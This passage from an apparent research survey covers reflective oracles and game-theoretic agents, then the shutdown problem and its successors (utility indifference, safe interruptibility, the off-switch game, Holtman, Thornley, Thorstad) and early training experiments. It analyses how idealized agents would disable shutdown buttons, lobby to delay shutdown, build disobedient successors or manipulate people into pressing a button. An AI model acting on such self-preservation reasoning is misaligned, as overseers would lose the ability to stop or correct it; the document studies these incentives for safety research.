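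## Reflective oracles in multi-agent theory

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's code. If each tried to predict the other by running its code, neither would finish. No other method of prediction can work for both of them either. If the first player were certain to choose heads, the second would predict this and choose tails, but the first would predict that and choose tails too.

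Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an oracle that could answer questions about the programs that use it. A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, but it can't in general answer questions about programs that consult a halting oracle.

### The program that does the opposite

A reflective oracle answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, where p is a number between 0 and 1. The program may flip coins and consult the same oracle, but we assume for now that it always finishes and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

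The hardest case is a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were less than 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making x equal to 1. If x were more than 1/2, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer no every time, making x equal to 0. Only x = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rule lets the oracle answer at random in that case.

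The oracle's odds of answering yes depend on p. If the program asks the same question with p = 0.7, the oracle has to answer yes 30% of the time, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

The oracle always answers yes when asked whether the original program outputs 1 with a probability above 0.49, and always answers no for 0.51. By narrowing the range, a program can estimate any other program's probability to any precision. But it can never establish that the probability is exactly 1/2, and this limit prevents a contradiction.

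To prove that such an oracle exists for all programs at once, Fallenstein and colleagues considered lists that assign a probability of yes to every question and a probability of 1 to every program. The rules give each list one or more permitted revisions, and a reflective oracle is a list that is a permitted revision of itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists, as long as the permitted revisions never jump abruptly. If the rules required a no at exact equality, the oracle's answer would jump from no to yes as a program's probability of outputting 1 passed p, and the oracle would have no consistent answer for a program that asks about its own output and does the opposite. Allowing any probability of yes at equality removes the jump.

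### Nash equilibria from the oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected payoffs of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. It then takes the action the oracle names. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may choose at random, and either choice is fine.

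In Matching Pennies, let g and h be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. With heads as action 1, the formula gives h for the first player and 1 − g for the second. If h were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails, and h would be 0. If h were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make h equal to 1. The only consistent values are g = h = 1/2, the game's one Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from either player's decision to randomize.

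Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium whenever the oracle is reflective, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach. For example, if two drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, both will drive on the left under one oracle and on the right under another. Unlike classical game theory, the theory doesn't need a separate list of players, because an agent treats other agents as part of the program that describes its environment.

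Computing a Nash equilibrium of a specially designed game can also give consistent oracle answers to a finite set of questions. This works when the programs in those questions ask the oracle only questions from the set, and only a limited number of times. With n questions and at most B oracle calls per program, the game has n(2B + 1) players, so ten questions and five calls per program require 110 players.

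### The grain-of-truth problem

These agents know each other's programs, whereas the players that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied in 1993 have to learn what the others are doing. Each player starts with a probability for each strategy an opponent might use, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plays the best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if the game repeats forever and every player gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use, a condition they called a grain of truth.

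The condition is hard to meet. The other players choose best responses to their own beliefs, so each player's set of possible strategies must include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

One small set that works comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the set contains only strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. One of them has no fixed round and never defects first. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. But if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set. Adding that response changes the players'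 beliefs and therefore their best responses, which may again fall outside the set.

The same problem affects AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a program can simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones, and plans the best actions. But no program can compute AIXI's own behavior, so AIXI doesn't consider environments that contain a second AIXI.

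In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) replaced AIXI's set of environments with those that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can simulate. They showed that this larger set contains the agents that reason about it.

The first obstacle was programs that sometimes run forever, since no general method can remove them from a list. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. An extended version of the oracle answers as though the missing 0.2 were divided in some way between the two outputs. Every program then describes a proper environment, so an agent can spread its prior probability over all of them.

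A program with the oracle can simulate the average of all these environments, weighted by the agent's beliefs, and compute the agent's best response to it. The best response requires the oracle because two actions may have exactly equal value. An ordinary program can estimate each value more and more accurately, but in a tie it may run forever without determining which action to choose. A single query to the oracle is enough to choose one. The agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so the set includes environments that contain it.

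This is a *technical use* of reflective oracles, since the set of environments could not even be defined without them.

#### Why earlier impossibility proofs do not apply

Several economists had proved that conditions like these cannot all hold at once. One of John Nachbar's conditions was, roughly, that for every randomizing strategy in the set, there is a non-random one that only makes moves the randomizing strategy might make. The oracle's set does not meet this condition because it includes a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to predict the move of program number t and makes the opposite move. Every non-random strategy in the set is one of these programs, so each makes at least one move that this strategy would not make.

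Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. If each payoff in Matching Pennies is changed by a tiny random amount, a player's two actions will almost never have exactly equal value to that player. Each player then prefers one action and stops randomizing, so an opponent who learned to predict that player could exploit them. This argument does not apply to the oracle's agents because the theory doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can influence the agents' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. Convergence in Matching Pennies therefore depends on exact equality, which real learning systems would have no obvious way to maintain.

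#### Players who do not know the game

Players who also have to learn the rules can play badly even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues gave an example in which the first player in Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the time, though it could win every round by always playing heads. But if each player's prior makes it very probable that departing from its pattern leads to zero reward forever, neither will ever test this belief.

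Their remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again, which makes it explore enough to learn. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1. The proofs of their multi-agent results are in Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which also contains the solution to the grain-of-truth problem.

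### What "limit-computable" offers

The 2015 proof showed that reflective oracles exist but gave no way to find one that covers all questions. Leike and colleagues described a procedure that approaches one. At stage k, it takes the first k questions and gives each a probability of yes that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the answers break any of the oracle's rules. If they don't, it moves on to stage k + 1, adding a question and refining the earlier answers. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries other answers.

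The answers to the early questions eventually settle, so the oracle is "limit-computable". Someone can stop the procedure at any time and use its current answers, but there is no general way to know whether those answers are close to the final ones. The computation also grows very quickly. At stage 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, although the procedure may not need to try them all.

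This gives a practitioner a program that would work with unlimited time, but no estimate of how long to run it and no guarantee for any finite run. Leike and colleagues called their solution "purely theoretical", but thought it might lead to practical methods.

### The 2025 revision

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem followed immediately from their result. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, concluded in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved this. The earlier paper defined a set of environments, but not the set of strategies that the theorem requires.

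Wyeth and colleagues supplied that set and proved the theorem for it. The main step was to construct one strategy that gives any sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other strategy in the set gives it, though the fraction can differ between those strategies. So if a player expects opponents to use this strategy, the player's beliefs contain a grain of truth whichever strategies in the set the opponents use. The players also don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the 2016 paper had claimed.

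The new paper also applies reflective oracles to an agent that is uncertain about its own behavior. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023, plans only its next move and predicts its later moves from what it has done before. This resembles game-playing programs that use a trained network to guess good moves instead of searching every continuation. Catt and others assumed that the agent's real strategy was among those it considered possible, but gave no set of strategies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues used the oracle to provide one.

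The theory's biggest weakness may be that all the players have to consult the same oracle. Two drivers with different reflective oracles could each confidently expect the other to take the wrong side of the road. Wyeth and colleagues found the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for people in general, but more reasonable for an agent predicting itself and perhaps for members of a common culture.

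### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI treats its own choices as coming from outside the world, but a real AI system is a physical part of its environment, which can affect or damage it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together as a single sequence, which they called joint AIXI.

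One test environment repeats the agent's last action back to it. The pattern is easy to notice, but for some action sequences the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct observation never converges to 1. These sequences are chosen adversarially, and joint AIXI might never produce them itself. The result shows that joint AIXI has no general guarantee of learning its environment, but not that it would fail in practice. A modified version of its predictor also learns any deterministic environment.

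The difficulty arises because joint AIXI's own behavior is not among its hypotheses. In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define a version of AIXI without this problem. Wyeth and Hutter called it an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach", partly because its behavior is limit-computable. They also noted that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear what it implies about an agent that improves itself. Their reference to the 2015 work is a *passing citation* under this report's definitions, because their theorems about joint AIXI don't use the oracle.

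#### Universes instead of environments

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed this approach much further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Most of them work at Google, and Hutter was a co-author. They began with a practical problem in training several AI agents together. Standard reinforcement learning adjusts an agent according to what worked in the past, which may be a poor guide if the other agents are learning too. Some newer methods account for the other agents' learning, but often assume that those agents don't do the same.

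An "embedded Bayesian agent" forms beliefs about the whole universe, with each hypothesis describing its own behavior, its environment, and other agents and how they learn. Its own actions are therefore evidence about the world. If it finds itself cooperating, it can become more confident that similar agents will cooperate. Self-AIXI can't draw this inference because it keeps its predictions about itself separate from its predictions about the environment.

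The difference matters most when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the agent believes there is a probability s that the other player will make the same choice it does, its expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and 5 − 4s for defecting. Cooperating is better when s is above 5/7 (about 71%), and s would be close to 1 for an exact copy.

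This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. The agents in the 2015 reflective-oracles paper use causal decision theory, which counts only what the action causes. Each would treat its copy's choice as fixed and defect, and mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium. The oracle is compatible with both theories, so the cooperation comes from the choice of decision theory.

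Meulemans and colleagues defined a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar it is to the others. They proved that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth eventually play approximately such an equilibrium. Under further conditions, the agents approach an "embedded equilibrium", in which their beliefs about similarity are also correct.

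They also argued that an agent that favors simple hypotheses will expect some similarity between agents without being told to. One program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones, so a universe with similar agents is simpler and gets a higher prior probability.

#### Which results need an oracle

The results about cooperation and equilibrium assume a grain of truth and do not depend on how an agent gets it. Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways to construct an agent that meets this assumption while considering every universe that a program can simulate. One extends the reflective-oracle construction of 2015 and 2016 from environments to universes.

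The other is their own "reflective universal inductor". A reflective oracle answers yes-or-no questions about individual programs, and an agent has to assemble its predictions from the answers. The inductor instead directly assigns probabilities to what will happen next. The universes among its hypotheses may contain agents that use the same inductor to make their own predictions. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such an inductor exists. Despite the name, it is based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, not on logical induction.

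The first construction makes technical use of reflective oracles. Because the second exists, the broader theory could do without them, though Meulemans and colleagues presented the inductor as an alternative to reflective oracles and called the original construction a "landmark".

They consider their agents a useful theoretical model of current AI systems, because a language model trained on records of actions and observations also predicts both. But a trained network has no oracle, and nothing guarantees that its predictions include a grain of truth. Researchers could test whether trained agents cooperate more with copies of themselves. The result would be evidence about the wider framework but not about reflective oracles, because a network can learn to predict its own behavior from examples without an oracle.

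## The 2015 corrigibility paper and its formal successors

The corrigibility paper concerns an ideal agent's goals rather than how it reasons, which is the subject of reflective oracles and logical induction. An agent that maximizes a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, can usually score higher if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to stop them from changing its goals, even if it knows they meant to give it different ones.

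Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to resist correction, rather than one that wants to resist but can't. They rejected two obvious remedies. The first penalizes the agent for deceiving people or blocking a shutdown, but the agent would then look for ways to influence people that the penalty doesn't cover. The second makes the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it learns from people what they want. Their counterexample is an agent that tries to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

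### A button and two goals

They studied a small version of the problem, in which the agent has a shutdown button. The programmers have two utility functions. U_N describes normal operation and may contain mistakes, because it is only a first attempt. U_S rewards a safe shutdown. The task is to combine them so that the agent meets five requirements:

- It shuts down if someone presses the button.
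- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
- It builds other agents, including new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. Suppose its task is worth 100 points under U_N, the programmers will press the button with probability 10%, and a proper shutdown is worth 0. If the agent simply switches from U_N to U_S after a press, it expects 90 points. By giving up 2 points to disable the button, it can be sure of 98, so it does.

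A bigger reward for shutdown, such as 150, gives the agent an incentive to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects changed. If it won a lottery, for example, it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown.

Soares and colleagues therefore adapted utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, which adjusts the reward automatically. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction term

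f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

where a is its first action and E is the expected value. In the example, f is 100 − 0 = 100, so a press is worth as much to the agent as no press. It now expects 100 points if it leaves the button alone and 98 if it disables it.

In general, the corrected agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. It still shuts down if someone does, because f depends only on its first action and so can't affect its choice of the second.

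### What the correction leaves unsolved

Suppose the agent writes software to run heavy machinery. Making the software obey shutdown commands takes one extra point of effort. If the machinery keeps running after someone presses the shutdown button, U_S is −1,000.

| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if someone presses | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
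| Ignores shutdown | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores shutdown because the correction cancels the entire penalty. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will not give up any U_N to keep its machinery or successors obedient. *Utility indifference*, a page on LessWrong, traces a flaw in a similar version to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility.

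The correction can also give the agent a reason to press the button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which raises E[U_N | not pressed] to 10, so the agent builds the arm. If a device already pressed the button after heads, the agent would remove it for the same reason. With higher stakes, the agent could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down after all but the best results.

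The corrected agent therefore reliably meets only the requirement to shut down when the button is pressed. Otherwise it maximizes U_N, but in the distorted sense that leads it to build the arm. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might remove the incentive to build the arm. They were less hopeful about ensuring obedient successors, because that takes effort away from U_N and the requirements do not say how much effort the agent should devote to it. An agent that put protecting its shutdown ability above everything else might waste great resources checking it repeatedly. U_S is also hard to write, because an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machines at once.

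Carey showed that the time at which the agent calculates its compensation also matters. If the compensation equals what the agent would expect once it reaches a situation where someone can press the button, the agent may still gain by avoiding that situation. It may also gain a little by using the button's parts for something else.

### Interrupting an agent that learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn by trial and error. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and people then have to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted that.

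The correction in the 2015 paper compensates the agent for what it loses. Orseau and Armstrong instead temporarily override the agent's choice of action, so that the learning algorithm treats the interruption as the agent's own decision. Whether this works depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of what comes next. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best next action, while Sarsa uses the action it actually takes. An interruption therefore lowers Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's.

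Their proof uses a world with two states and counts each reward half as much as one a step earlier. The agent can earn 0.9 forever in the first state, worth 1.8 in total. Or it can earn 1 and move to the second state, where it earns 1 again unless someone interrupts it. That route is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if people interrupt half the time. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore avoids the place where they happen. Sarsa learns this avoidance, but no longer does so if its updates use an action the agent would have chosen itself.

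The guarantee holds only in the long run, and it requires that button presses early in training sometimes have no effect, because constant interruptions could keep the agent from exploring. The probability that a press takes effect rises toward 1. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers had written a correct reward function, whereas U_N in the 2015 model may be wrong. They kept the aim of building an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it, but dropped U_S and the requirement about successors. Such an agent has no reason to disable its button or to repair it.

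*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) cites Armstrong's compensatory rewards as a first attempt at the problem and Soares and colleagues for extending the idea. MIRI's announcement of the paper called it "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility. That seems fair, since its question comes partly from the 2015 corrigibility paper but its proofs don't use that paper's model.

### Deferring to a human

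*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is uncertain about its goal, the remedy that Soares and colleagues had rejected. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a human decide. It wants whatever the human wants, but only the human knows how much the action is worth.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The off switch is useful to the robot because the human's decision contains information about whether the action is good.

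The robot has less reason to defer if the human makes mistakes or the robot is already confident. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting as long as e is below 40%. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 − 10e from waiting, so it defers only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

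Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose worse actions to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of one of MIRI's MIRIx workshops, extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It showed that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

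The off-switch game keeps the button and the question of whether an agent will let people use it. It replaces U_N and U_S with a single utility function, the human's. It has one round and no successor agents, and the robot cannot influence the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that their model was "similar in spirit" to the shutdown problem, but their theorems do not depend on the 2015 paper.

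"The Off-Switch Game" also explains why the 2015 agent could at best be indifferent to shutdown. If the off switch is pressed at random, as if by lightning, the robot learns nothing from the press and can't gain by allowing it. The robot in the off-switch model can gain, but only if it is trying to serve the human. The agent in the 2015 paper that drugs people is also trying to satisfy them, but by a mistaken standard that a shutdown command does not change. Carey's work on programming errors raises the same objection within the off-switch model.

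### Repairing the correction term

Koen Holtman stayed closest to the 2015 model. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), he listed the same five requirements, kept separate goals for before and after the shutdown button is pressed, and looked for a better correction term.

In the example, an agent runs a car factory. Petrol cars earn 2 points each until people press a button to end their production, and −2 afterward. Electric cars always earn 1. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and spend the rest of its effort lobbying to change the date of the button press. Without a correction, it lobbies for delay. If each round delays the press by five steps, the agent lobbies every fifth step and the press never comes. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying in one version of the simulation. A smaller reward makes the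 agent lobby for delay, and a larger one makes it lobby for an earlier press.

Holtman's correction is the value of continuing with the old goal minus the value of continuing with the new one, both calculated from the state of the world when the button is pressed. After tails, the old goal has a value of 0, so pressing the button then gains the agent nothing, and it no longer has a reason to build the coin-watching arm. In the factory, the corrected agent does not lobby at any level of lobbying power that Holtman tested.

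Holtman blamed part of the successor problem on how Soares and colleagues had modeled the agent. In their model, the utility function exists outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world. If the agent lost the part about shutdown, it would act in ways that its current reward function scores lower, so it tries to keep that part as long as someone might press the shutdown button. Holtman reported proofs that this agent meets all five requirements in a large set of worlds.

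The proofs do not cover hostile worlds. In one simulation, a magical cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, it accepts only when offered just over 5,000 cars. But a very large penalty could make the agent devote a lot of resources to protecting its code from meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to alter that code. Designers also have to make sure that the agent loses some reward by pressing or disabling the button, because the correction does not cancel other rewards for doing so.

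Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaced the button with a terminal through which people can keep revising the agent's goal. Holtman claims in the abstract only that the design suppresses the incentive to manipulate those people "partially, and sometimes fully". Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, described agents that choose the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then perform it in the real one. This resembles the change in reasoning that Soares and colleagues suggested for the problem with the arm.

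Holtman also found an agent that provably meets all five requirements but is less corrigible than one would like, so the requirements don't fully define corrigibility, even for agents with a simple button.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) continued this line of work. It first lets the agent refuse updates to its goal without penalty, which makes it pointless for the agent to try to block them. The agent's reward for each action is then the value the action would have had if the agent had refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its future goals.

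For example, an agent can walk straight to a target through a spot where people may shut it down, or take a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown and 6 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9. Under the new reward, with a bonus of 0.1, the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses and 10.1 if it accepts, while the detour is worth at most 9.1, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown.

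Hudson claimed that this meets four of the 2015 requirements and that an extension handles successor agents. The scheme compensates the agent for what it would lose by accepting correction, much as the 2015 term did. It shares a weakness with Holtman's design, in that an agent that loses nothing by disrupting the update channel has no strict reason to leave it alone.

### Agents without a preference about shutdown

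Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, asked in *The shutdown problem* (2024) how far the difficulty extends beyond particular utility functions. The theorems build on those of Soares and colleagues but are about an agent's preferences. In one of them, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley assumed six conditions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it plans by working backward from later choices, and that it has no preference about tampering with the button in itself.

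If such an agent even slightly prefers the outcome it expects without a button press to the one it expects after a press, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause the press. The 2015 correction therefore had to make the agent value the two outcomes exactly equally.

Thornley (2025) proposes building agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers three coins to one if it will run for five steps either way. But it has no preference between one coin in a two-step run and 100 coins in a five-step run, so it has no reason to give up coins for a longer run. This lack of preference differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose coffee if it comes with a dollar, but an agent with no preference between two run lengths would still have none if one of them came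 with an extra coin.

Thornley's version of the shutdown problem kept the button and the rules against causing or preventing a press, but dropped the two utility functions and the requirement about successors. Hudson objected that the agent falls short of corrigibility because it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed agents that want to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn people that it had dangerous abilities. The proposal drops the rule that an agent must not cause its own shutdown button to be pressed. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argued that this problem is not so serious.

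### Is shutdown really difficult?

The philosopher David Thorstad disputed how people use these results in arguments that AI could destroy humanity. A common objection to such arguments is that people could switch off a dangerous system, and the shutdown problem is supposed to answer that objection. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argued that this answer needs a much narrower claim, namely that it is difficult to build a competent agent that obeys a shutdown request, and does not try to prevent one, when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad left out the requirements about repairing safety measures and the obedience of successors, and allowed the agent to encourage its own shutdown, since that could be desirable before a catastrophe.

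Self-preservation helps with many goals, but an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. Most goals would also suffer in an existential catastrophe. According to Thorstad, the usual argument works only with further assumptions about what the agent cares about and how much. He also thought the few experiments on shutdown resistance in language models were too limited to justify those assumptions.

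His reply to Thornley uses the example of his dog, who likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when asked. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request. An urgent request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes would also object to tampering with the button after they had asked it to stop, and so would violate Thornley's condition that tampering does not matter in itself.

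Thorstad made a similar objection to Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who showed in 2023 that trained agents could be very likely to avoid shutdown in certain new situations. They assumed that all reward functions that fit the training data are equally likely, even those that assign wildly different rewards in situations the agent has never met. Thorstad argued that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either.

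He also argued that Thornley's proposed agents would have a high "safety tax". Suppose a robot can collect one coin in a short run, or 100 if it presses a button that extends the run. An ordinary agent collects 100, but an agent that is neutral between lengths chooses each half the time and averages 50.5. This agent can look perfectly useful if someone compares it only with the best possible result for each length. The loss can grow without limit, although it matters less if the extra time is worth little or people want the system to stop by default.

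The earlier work already contains part of a reply to Thorstad. His argument about requests assumes that the agent cares about people's wishes and learns the right lesson from a command. Soares and colleagues began from a goal that might be wrong in ways its designers had not noticed, and their drugging agent cares about people without accepting correction. That example shows that resistance is possible, but Thorstad asked whether it is likely in a catastrophe, and the theorems don't settle that. Thornley had also argued that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering with shutdown buttons. Thorstad thought this mattered only if the agents were already disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop.

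### One problem or several?

The work from Soares and colleagues through Holtman to Hudson is cumulative. Holtman's design reuses the 2015 paper's requirements and the structure of its correction term, and fixes two specific failures. Hudson mostly uses the requirements as a standard, and introduces a new definition of corrigibility and a different construction. By that standard, researchers have made progress on the problem that Soares and colleagues left open, at least for idealized agents.

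The other successors answer different questions. Orseau and Armstrong asked how to stop interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent that already shares our goals should defer to us, and Thornley asked which kinds of preferences are compatible with not interfering with a shutdown button. A solution to one problem need not help with the others. For example, a Q-learning agent with a faulty reward can be safely interruptible and still do harm until someone stops it, and the kind of agent Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied may have good reason to ignore a confused human.

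These papers also disagree about what a solution would look like. Soares and colleagues and Thornley count an agent that tries to cause its own shutdown as a failure, Thorstad sometimes welcomes that behavior, and Goldstein and Robinson make it the goal. So "the shutdown problem" is better understood as a family of problems that share an example. This would probably not surprise Soares and colleagues, who described the button as a toy model and expected the eventual theory of corrigible reasoning to look nothing like theirs.

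## Corrigibility in experiments on trained models

Most of the work that followed the 2015 corrigibility paper studied idealized agents. This work shows what an agent has reason to do, but not what a trained network will do. Some researchers have since turned a formal proposal into a training method and tested it. Others tested whether models trained without any such proposal would let people stop or change them.

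### Agents that choose at random how long to run

Thornley's proposed agents have preferences only between runs of the same length. Nobody can write preferences directly into a neural network, so the proposal needs a training method. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They defined preferences by behavior, so an agent prefers one of two options if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. The training should therefore produce an agent that picks a run length at random and then does as well as it can in the time available.

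Their agents collect coins in a gridworld, a small grid of tiles. A run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays a series of runs in the same gridworld and can't remember the earlier ones. In run number i, its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The last term, m, is the most that the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Dividing by m keeps long runs from paying more just because they leave time for more coins.

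Suppose there are two lengths and λ is 0.9. In the second run, the reward is multiplied by 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and by 1.05 if it switches. If the agent picks the same length every time, its reward is multiplied by 0.62 in the tenth run and by 0.04 in the 64th. Alternating would work well, but the agent can't remember its last choice, so its best option is to choose each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximizes this reward is perfectly neutral between lengths and collects as much as possible at each length.

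In their main gridworld, the button extends a run from four steps to eight, and the best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, which is 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Average neutrality was 0.995 with the new reward and 0.199 with the ordinary one. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. Usefulness was 0.900 with the new reward and 0.936 with the ordinary one. Choosing a short run with little to collect does not lower the usefulness score, so the score leaves out the loss that Thorstad objected to.

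Designers may not know m for a real task, so the team also removed the division by m and gave one length a higher reward than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length's reward was ten times the other's. But an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 picks its favorite length about 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues argued that this would still be good enough, because an agent that lets a biased coin decide how long it runs could have chosen the length directly, so it would be foolish to spend resources on biasing the coin further.

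#### Larger agents and a language model

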